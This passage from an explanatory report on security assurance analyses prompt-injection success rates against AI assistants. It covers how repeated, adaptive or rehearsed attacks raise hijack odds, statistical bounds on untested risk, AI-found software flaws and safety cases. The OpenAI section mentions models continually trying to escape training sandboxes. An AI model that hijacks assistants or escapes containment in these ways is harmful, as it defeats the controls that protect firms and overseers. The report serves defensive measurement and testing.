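More attempts would raise the total even without learning, so the researchers ran a separate comparison with the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without it won none. Memory also helped defenders in another comparison, where attackers won 57% of battles against defenders that forgot each round and 31% against defenders that remembered. This suggests that the office assistant might resist better if it could recognise a persistent correspondent, although an attacker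 can also plant text in its memory.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model, attackers got a session secret out of Opus 4.6 in 30 battles and out of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When the attackers invented authority instead, Opus 4.6 lost no battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 26. Adding a paragraph that told the defenders to trust the original task over later additions stopped all the invented-authority attacks in its test, but had no effect on how often secrets leaked. The firm wants to keep records secret, so an average across all kinds of misbehaviour would be a poor guide.

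The judge also affected the results. In an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Jain and colleagues reported rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, apparently from scoring the same 945 battles differently. Their main tests had only five battles for each scenario and pair of models, and the defenders described what they would do instead of using real tools.

### What the 2026 system cards report

In a system card, a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a new model. Several cards now include success rates for prompt injection.

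| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February), operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6, writing code, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% across 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May), Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July), same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
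| GPT-6 Astra (September), OpenAI's own automated attacks | 0.21%, averaged over all queries | Reported only as an average per query |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards reduced the 78.6% figure to 57.1%. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for the later Claude models.

Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have almost equal results on a single attempt, but they were tested quite differently. Anthropic's benchmark uses 1,130 prepared attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, so the 15 attempts don't seem to include attacks written specifically to beat Opus 5. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacker it also uses to train its models. A model may do better against an attacker used in its training than against an unfamiliar one.

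Both averages are correct, but they also measure different things. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 3.8% of queries in OpenAI's test, while attackers on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against it within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. For jailbreaks, OpenAI does report whether a model withstands every attempt up to a given number, which would be more useful to the firm than an average per query.

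The ranking of two models can reverse between tests in the same system card. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Claude Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 5.9% within 15 attempts. In another test, without safeguards, Anthropic reports rates of 29.7% for Mythos 5, 0.93% for Sonnet 5, 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.70% for Opus 5.

That second test seems to be the browser agent test, in which VentureBeat says professional red teamers worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 scored 0% in browser tests with Anthropic's safeguards in place. A firm that put the same model into its own software wouldn't necessarily get those safeguards.

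The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team used the same model, but attackers' success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defensive software. The firm therefore has to test its own office assistant, and the system card can only help it choose which models to try.

A few researchers have begun to report results in a form that would make models easier to compare. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) sets 16 cooperating agents against Gemini and open-weight models and measures the share of scenarios in which the first k attempts all fail, including for k = 150. If every developer published this share for each k, using the same scenarios and attackers, customers could compare their models.

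### From one attempt to a thousand

Suppose each injected email has a 0.5% chance of hijacking the office assistant, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the indirect injection contest. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 73 (the invented yearly number used earlier) | 31% |
| 100 | 39% |
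| 1,000 | 99.3% |

If the firm used the 2% rate that ignores concealment, 100 attempts would already give an 87% chance.

Repeated attempts also widen the uncertainty. For the test with 3 successes in 600, the interval for the chance of at least one hijacking in 100 attempts is about 16% to 77%, so the firm would hardly know whether to expect one.

Real attempts are not independent, and resending the same text usually gives a lower overall chance of success than the formula predicts. Suppose 1 wording in 20 works 10% of the time and the rest never work, so the average is again 0.5%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 5% chance of success, because 19 times out of 20 that wording never works. An attacker who sends 100 different wordings still has a 39% chance.

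*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports tests on a very small open model that obeyed injections easily. Ten varied attempts succeeded at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt, though the intervals around these figures overlap.

Differences between tasks have the same effect on an average. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates on one benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. Evidently, some combinations of task and attack still fail after 100 attempts, while others succeed within a few. A firm can't tell from the average which of these its own assistant is closer to.

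Learning, by contrast, makes attackers more likely to succeed over repeated rounds than independent attempts would. The published percentages imply that only 3 of 945 first rounds in the multi-round battles succeeded. At that rate, 15 independent rounds would have produced successes in about 5% of battles, but attackers won 11.4%. Three successes are too few for a precise comparison, but comparing battles with and without history also suggests that learning helps attackers.

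An attacker can also rehearse on the same model and similar software, where a limit on suspicious emails wouldn't count the attempts. When Jain and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, 67% worked again, so the first email to reach the target after rehearsal might have roughly that chance of success. Rehearsing on a different model is much less useful, because only 12% of the attacks worked when repeated on a different model.

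For the office assistant, the firm should treat the independent calculation as a rough guide to the risk from strangers who try many different wordings. It should assume much worse odds against an attacker who has rehearsed.

### Whether falling rates are progress

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post (quoted in Willison, 2026).

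Comparisons of models on the same test provide good evidence of progress. Fewer than half as many attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts, and about an eighth as many succeeded in the test without safeguards. Lower success rates protect people from criminals who send the same text to thousands of firms. If the rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the average number of attempts needed for a success rises from 200 to 2,000, and an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts has a 39% chance of at least one success instead of 99.3%.

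A persistent attacker can cancel that improvement by making ten times as many attempts. The success rate also covers only the attacks tested. MetaSecAlign's developers measured a rate of 2%, but a new attacker reached 96%. Anthropic has been cautious about a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

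The sceptics are right about any claim that rests on the model alone, because no rate in the system cards comes close to supporting a promise of no leaks against a persistent attacker. But a lower rate still helps. Suppose the controls outside the model let through 1 hijacked request in 1,000, at random. Over 1,000 emails containing injected instructions, the chance of a leak would be 63% for a model that obeyed every one and 0.5% for a model that obeyed 0.5% of them.

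That calculation fails if the attacker finds a route that the outside controls don't cover. Every hijacked request could then get through, and the chance of a leak would return to 99.3%. The firm should therefore spend money on finding these routes before paying for a model with a slightly lower hijack rate.

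## Estimating what testing missed

Testers who look for uncovered routes may find none. Years without a known attack don't show that a system is secure, but if testers try one kind of attack a known number of times and it always fails, they can estimate an upper limit on its success rate. When testers find flaws, they can use the pattern of their findings to roughly estimate how many remain.

### When no attack succeeds

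Suppose the office assistant's red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a marked record out, and none succeeds. Let p be the true chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find how large p could be before such a run became surprising, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/300, or 1%. After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

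If the true rate were above 1%, a test like this would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the firm had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Even if 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 100 further attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts, none successful | Upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 100 more, at that bound |
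|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

If the assistant faces 73 injection attempts a year (an invented figure), the red team would need to make about 21,800 attempts without a success to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any attack succeeding in a year is at most 1%.

Several common shortcuts weaken the bound. If the 300 attempts were 30 wordings sent ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the firm has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. If the judge overlooks half of all successes, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If attempt 200 succeeds, the firm fixes the flaw, and the last 100 attempts fail, the bound for the repaired system is 3%, because the earlier attempts tested a different system.

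### The attacker chooses the next attempt

Medical researchers use the rule of three when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. Future patients may differ from those in the trial, but not deliberately, whereas attackers choose their emails to defeat the assistant.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 hijacks the assistant every time. A red team that tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, and the team's upper bound of 1% on the success rate is correct for random wordings. An attacker who finds the successful wording can send only that one and succeed every time. The adaptive attacks on twelve published defences undermined the developers' test results in much the same way.

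The bound therefore describes attempts produced in the same way as those in the test. The firm can make the bound more relevant by using strong, adaptive testers, but it can't calculate how far the bound applies to a method that no tester tried.

### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The same method, capture–recapture, works for estimating how many flaws a system has if two teams test it separately.

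Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 imply a total of

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The teams know of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain unknown. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap: with 4 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 75, and with 8 it would be about 38.

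The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose 5 of the 6 shared flaws were so obvious that any team would find them. Without those, the teams found 15 and 10 harder flaws with only 1 in common, which gives an estimate of 150 harder flaws. The same two lists then give an estimated total of 155 flaws, 126 of them undiscovered. The ten professionals who tested a university network found this sort of mixture of obvious and harder flaws.

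Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one team tests email and the other tests the package proxy, they may find no flaws in common, and the formula then gives no finite answer. Flaws that neither team had the skill or access to find don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out.

### The chance of something new

A firm may care less about the total than about whether more testing would reveal anything new. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next attempt will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of attempts. If a red team has made 1,000 attempts and seen 5 kinds of failure once each, that chance is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

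An attempt picked at random from the 1,000 and treated as the last would have shown a new kind of failure only if it was one of the 5 whose kind appeared in no other attempt. The chance of picking one of those is 0.5%. Kinds that appeared more than once don't count towards the 5, however serious they are. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) repeats the statistician I. J. Good's account that Alan Turing developed the estimators while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

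Böhme applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs for another program and checks whether any of them crash it. He treats each kind of behaviour, such as each distinct path through the code, as a species, so testers have something to count even when they have found no errors. If a million inputs have produced no error, but 50 of them each took a path that no other input took, the next input has about a 0.005% chance of taking a new path. A first error would also be new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than that.

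*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a way to estimate how much further testing would reduce this figure, using an estimate of how many kinds remain unseen. If the red team's 0.5% is spread equally over ten unseen kinds, each has a 0.05% chance of appearing on any attempt. Doubling the testing with another 1,000 attempts would leave each kind with about a 61% chance of still being unseen (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰), so the estimate would fall only to about 0.3%.

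These estimates assume that inputs keep coming from the same source. A red team that learns from its failures breaks this assumption, and so does a real attacker. The estimates also depend on how the firm categorises behaviour. If it grouped the office assistant's behaviour by the tools called, "look up a customer, then send an email" would cover both a proper reply and a leak, so the first leak would look like something the testers had already seen.

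### Why each new flaw costs more

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how many more machines fuzzers need to find more bugs. They ran two leading fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years' worth of processor time. Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs in half the time, but each additional bug found in the same time could require another doubling. At that rate, finding ten more bugs in a day would take about 1,000 times as many machines.

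This result can arise, for example, if each remaining flaw is half as likely to appear on a given input as the one before it. Testing finds the common flaws first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an earlier argument that testing large systems soon reaches diminishing returns for this reason.

Repeating a discovery, by contrast, takes little effort, so an attacker with the same fuzzer can quickly find whatever the firm found and failed to repair. A steep rise in the effort needed to find new flaws also doesn't mean that few remain. The search method may just have run out of easy ones, while another method would find flaws that the first rarely reaches.

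### What AI models found in well-tested software

A large practical test of that possibility came in 2026, when Anthropic used its AI model Claude Mythos Preview to search software that people had been testing for decades. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It was found in a set of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

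The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed heavily and written papers about. The flaw appears only when a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, or sections, whereas ordinary video uses a handful. A fuzzer that changes ordinary files at random would almost never produce such a frame. Its operators could have calculated a tiny residual risk, but that estimate would have been accurate only for the files their fuzzer was likely to generate. Carlini and colleagues considered this flaw hard to turn into a working attack.

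Anthropic then extended the search through Project Glasswing, a programme with about 50 partners. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A team that relied on the older model's results would have badly underestimated how many vulnerabilities remained.

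Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in them and rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. Outside security firms checked most of the sample that Anthropic had assessed by then. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, checked the results of two AI scans themselves. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes these checks in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

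| Search | Who checked | Findings checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, findings rated high or critical, to 22 May | Mostly firms hired by Anthropic | 1,752 | 1,587 valid (90.6%), of which 1,094 were high or critical |
| Open-source projects, all severities, to 2 November | Firms hired by Anthropic | 6,376 | 6,009 valid (94.2%) |
| curl, with Mythos | curl's security team | 5 | 1 vulnerability, of low severity |
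| curl, with OSS-Scanner | curl's maintainers | 45 | 5 vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs |

Part of the gap between the confirmation rates probably comes from what each group counts as a valid finding. Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as valid if an outside firm judges it to be real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers would consider it outside their threat model. In the OSS-Scanner results, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) were real bugs of some kind, which is close to Anthropic's rate, but only 5 of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard.

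Severity ratings show a similar gap. Carlini and colleagues found that their contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers know better than a contractor whether anyone can reach the faulty code, although they may also have reasons to understate a problem.

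Garrity also doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate because the company's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than repaired ones (202). That inference is weaker because, according to *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit gives the entry a new identifier.

By 2 November, the outside firms had reviewed 17% of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check, and knew of patches for 629. It calls patches a more reliable measure than the confirmation rate, but a slow one. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticises the company for withholding details and disputes that Mythos is better at this work than other models.

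Stenberg also saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he points out that the earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, so comparing totals doesn't show which tool is better. Even the sceptics agree that AI tools find real flaws in old code. Stenberg considers them significantly better than traditional code analysers, and says they have so far found only new examples of familiar kinds of error.

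The age of software and the amount of past testing are therefore weaker evidence of its security than they used to be. A clean test result from 2024 is evidence only about the flaws that 2024 methods could find.

### How often separate searchers find the same flaw

Rediscovery rates measure the same kind of overlap as capture–recapture, on a larger scale. They matter because a flaw that one group knows about but hasn't fixed is more dangerous if others are likely to find it.

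In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. The paper also cites an older study of Microsoft's security bulletins that put the rate at just under 8%.

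RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) found a lower chance that somebody else would discover the same vulnerability, at 5.7% within a year and below 1% within 90 days. The study covered 207 exploits that a private group had between 2002 and 2016 for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that 40% of the vulnerabilities eventually became public.

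The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted repeat reports to developers, in products that many people search at once, often for a reward. RAND compared one private collection with public information, so it would miss a second group that found a flaw and kept it secret. In slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) says that comparing several private collections would be better and that the results apply only to similar data. Herr and Ablon (2017) point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that the period matters too. If the yearly rate stayed at 5.7%, about a third of the flaws would have a second finder within seven years.

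A low rate of rediscovery means that others are less likely to find a flaw that an organisation keeps secret. But if separate searchers rarely find the same flaws, there are probably many left.

AI seems to have raised the rate at which people who use similar tools find the same bugs. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its private security mailing list, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) attributes this to researchers repeatedly finding the same flaws with similar AI tools. Under a proposed addition to the kernel's reporting instructions, people would treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

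Anthropic's records also contain collisions. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and in November the company lowered its totals partly because many of its reported findings duplicated each other. Neither these counts nor Torvalds' complaint gives a percentage comparable with the 2017 studies. More people are also searching, which would increase duplicates even if the tools hadn't changed. Still, the 5.7% figure is a poor guide to flaws that a widely available model can find, and a firm should assume that others will find them soon.

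This also affects capture–recapture. Suppose the office assistant's two teams both rely on the same AI model and find 20 and 15 flaws, with 12 in common. The formula estimates 25 flaws in total, of which the teams have already found 23. But both teams may have missed the same flaws because they used the same model, so the true total could be higher. The firm should therefore hire teams with different tools and methods.

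### Wording the result

A test report should state what the testers tried, against which version, how often, and with what result. It can also give an estimate and the assumption it depends on. The figures below are the invented ones used above.

| Wording that claims too much | Wording that the test supports |
|---|---|
| "The assistant resists prompt injection." | "None of 300 independent attempts got a marked record to the testers' server. For attempts of the same kind, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1%." |
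| "The testers found the assistant's flaws." | "Two teams found 29 flaws. Their overlap suggests about 21 more, which is probably too low because some flaws were easy to find." |
| "Further testing would add little." | "Five kinds of failure appeared once each in 1,000 attempts. About 1 in 200 further attempts of the same kind would show a new one." |
| "An AI scan confirmed that the proxy is secure." | "A scan with the named model on the stated date reported no vulnerabilities in the proxy's code. Nobody has measured how many it misses." |

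The report should define "of the same kind" next to the phrase. For the 300 attempts, it could say that two testers who knew the assistant's design wrote the emails, revised them after each failure for ten days, and did not publish software packages. Readers can then see that the test covered attackers who keep sending emails but not attackers who publish packages. If the testers revised their emails after each failure, the attempts were not strictly independent, and the report should call the 1% figure approximate.

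The report should also give the number of attempts made since the last repair, the judge's error rate, and any successes the firm excluded, with reasons. If the firm changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool, the 300 attempts apply only to the old version, and the count for the new version starts at zero.

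## Writing the assurance case and having it audited

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. It explains how 300 failed attacks, a proof about the mail gateway and a penetration test together support the claim about the office assistant, which even a careful test report doesn't do. The best-known type is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A security case has the same form but must account for people who are trying to make its conclusion false.

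### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the modern form of the assurance case to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how a system's design and tests made it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise that argument around explicit claims. The main claim is at the top of a tree and is divided into sub-claims, which are divided again until each one is supported by evidence.

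The two common notations for drawing the tree are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). CAE is named after its parts. GSN calls a claim a goal, an argument a strategy and a piece of evidence a solution, and has separate symbols for context and assumptions. The choice matters little as long as the reviewers can read the result. In both notations, teams tend to neglect the argument, because a folder of test reports already looks like an assurance case.

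The table shows a fragment for the office assistant. All the results in it are invented.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For twelve months, no text written by an outsider will cause a customer record to reach an unapproved destination | The three sub-claims |
| Sub-claim 1 | Outside text cannot widen the assistant's permissions | The assistant has no command for changing permissions; testers who controlled its tool requests for seven days gained no new access |
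| Sub-claim 2 | A check outside the model covers every outbound route | The threat model lists the routes; testers tried to send a marked record by each one, and all the attempts failed |
| Sub-claim 3 | Staff notice a failed control in time to prevent a leak | Testers switched off the gateway's check in a drill and timed the response |
| Defeater A, against sub-claim 2 | The list of routes may be incomplete, because the people who built the assistant wrote it | Nobody has compared the list with the network's own records |
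| Defeater B, against sub-claim 3 | In the drill, the assistant went on sending mail for 12 minutes | The drill's log |

A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe its opposite. Defeater A is undercutting because it doesn't show that an unchecked route exists. The firm could answer it by comparing the list with a month of outgoing connections and asking someone outside the team to trace the routes again.

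Defeater B is rebutting. A record can leave in a second, so staff who take 12 minutes to react have not prevented anything. Training them to react faster would help little. The firm should instead make the gateway stop all mail whenever its check stops working, and then repeat the drill.

The fragment has another gap, which neither defeater covers. All three sub-claims could be true while the top claim was false, because a check can cover a route and still allow a transfer it should refuse. For example, the gateway might let one customer's record go to another customer. The case therefore needs a fourth sub-claim, that each check refuses every unapproved transfer, and an assumption that the list is correct.

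### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method is meant to expose gaps of this kind. They distinguish deductive steps, in which the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them, from inductive steps, in which the sub-claims only make it likely. Many steps in existing cases are inductive, and they want every step to be made deductive if possible, usually by adding a side condition. For sub-claim 2, the side condition would be "these are all the outbound routes". They suggest filling a gap during system development with a placeholder that has no evidence behind it, so that nobody forgets the gap.

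A side condition puts the firm's uncertainty about its list of routes into a single sentence that a reviewer can challenge, but it doesn't make the firm any more certain.

Assurance 2.0 also changes how people weigh evidence. It requires evidence to fit the claim better than it fits the opposite claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means of deciding whether software has passed a test. Its developers had checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the software, but if the requirements have changed since then, that check doesn't show how the oracle handles the new ones.

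One measure that they recommend compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Let c be the claim that there is no unchecked route out of the office assistant, and let e be a test that finds none. If c is true, the test is certain to find none, so P(e | c) = 1. Suppose testers who can only send email would miss an existing route 80% of the time. Their clean result scores (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or 0.11. If testers with direct control of the assistant's tools would miss it only 10% of the time, their clean result scores 0.82. Someone who started with even odds should be 56% confident in the claim after the first test alone and 91% confident after the second alone,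 although both reports would contain the same finding.

Those miss rates are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate them. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against numbers here and accept "low", "medium" and "high". According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they have also argued that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. That caution seems right, because in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway showed that published techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument could produce implausible results.

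The method's stopping rule is harder to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in a case justified once its developers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts can stay if somebody has examined and consciously accepted them. But the developers have to judge when they have reached that point, and the experiments on threat modelling suggest that people are poor at judging what they have missed.

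### The Nimrod case and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave found that about 40% of the hazards in it were still "open" and 30% "unclassified" when BAE Systems presented it as finished.

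He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for more than 30 years. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Critics of assurance cases often cite the Nimrod as an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information in favour of what one already thinks. The format seems to invite this bias, because writers start with the conclusion they want and look for support. A software firm faces the same temptation when it writes its security case after building the product and promising a release date.

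Outside reviewers can help, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that they usually look at a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Assurance 2.0 therefore has the people writing the case state the opposite of each claim as they go and record their search for defeaters in the case. It also recommends a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. At the office assistant's firm, someone would use the same test results to write the strongest argument that a record will leak within the year. That person should probably not report to the manager who wants to release the product.

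Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by people who know the aircraft, with less help from outside consultants. These aims are somewhat at odds with a method that adds side conditions, counterclaims and lists of defeaters. The firm could keep the full case for its reviewers and give decision-makers one page with the claim, the assumptions and the remaining doubts.

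Language models can help find defeaters, as *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes. The same cautions apply as when a model suggests threats.

There is little evidence that security cases work as intended. Mazen Mohamad, Jan-Philipp Steghöfer and Riccardo Scandariato reviewed 51 papers on them in 2021. Many of the papers discussed why security cases were important and when to use them, but few gave practitioners concrete help building and maintaining one. Some methods existed, but they were poorly validated. We therefore don't know how much a security case reduces the chance of a break-in. For now, the best reason to write one is that doing so exposes gaps, such as the missing fourth sub-claim, early enough to close them.

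### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have begun to consider safety cases for their most capable models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

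The summer's incidents had made containment urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, cites both the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's highest level of cyber capability. The security part of the September proposal responds to failures like those in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and research infrastructure, using copies of the models still in training. It also wants them to attack every service a model could touch, such as an internet cache. Agents' transcripts would go into write-once storage so that nobody could edit them later.

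*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, gives the most detailed account of the review process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the contents of the case. If anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

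The dissent report is close to a search for defeaters, and the pause rule means that what the search finds can lead to a pause. Together they address two faults of the Nimrod case, which had no effective critic and which people treated as finished. The main weakness is that everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which also decides whether a problem is serious enough to invalidate the case. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out internal and external deployment.

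In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The company also said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models were continually trying to get out. On 1 December, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. It did not specify who would enforce this or what role governments would have.

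Outside assessors have started work too. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

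As thezvi points out, these terms are less generous than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. They still let readers see where evidence is missing. The first assessments focus on alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and related safeguards, so they are not an audit of OpenAI's network security.

### What a certificate covers

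Most firms will never have six researchers on site for four months, so they buy a standard certificate or report instead. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes evaluation schemes from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria as providing structured third-party evidence in place of an understanding that no buyer of a complex product can reach alone. Buyers still need to know what the third party examined.

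| Scheme | What the assessors examine | Who does it | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One version of a product, in a stated configuration, against security requirements in a published document | A licensed laboratory; a national body issues the certificate | Usually five years, for that version |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security, within a scope that it chooses | A certification body, normally an accredited one | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
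| SOC 2, Type 1 | Whether a service provider has designed suitable controls | An independent accounting firm | A single date |
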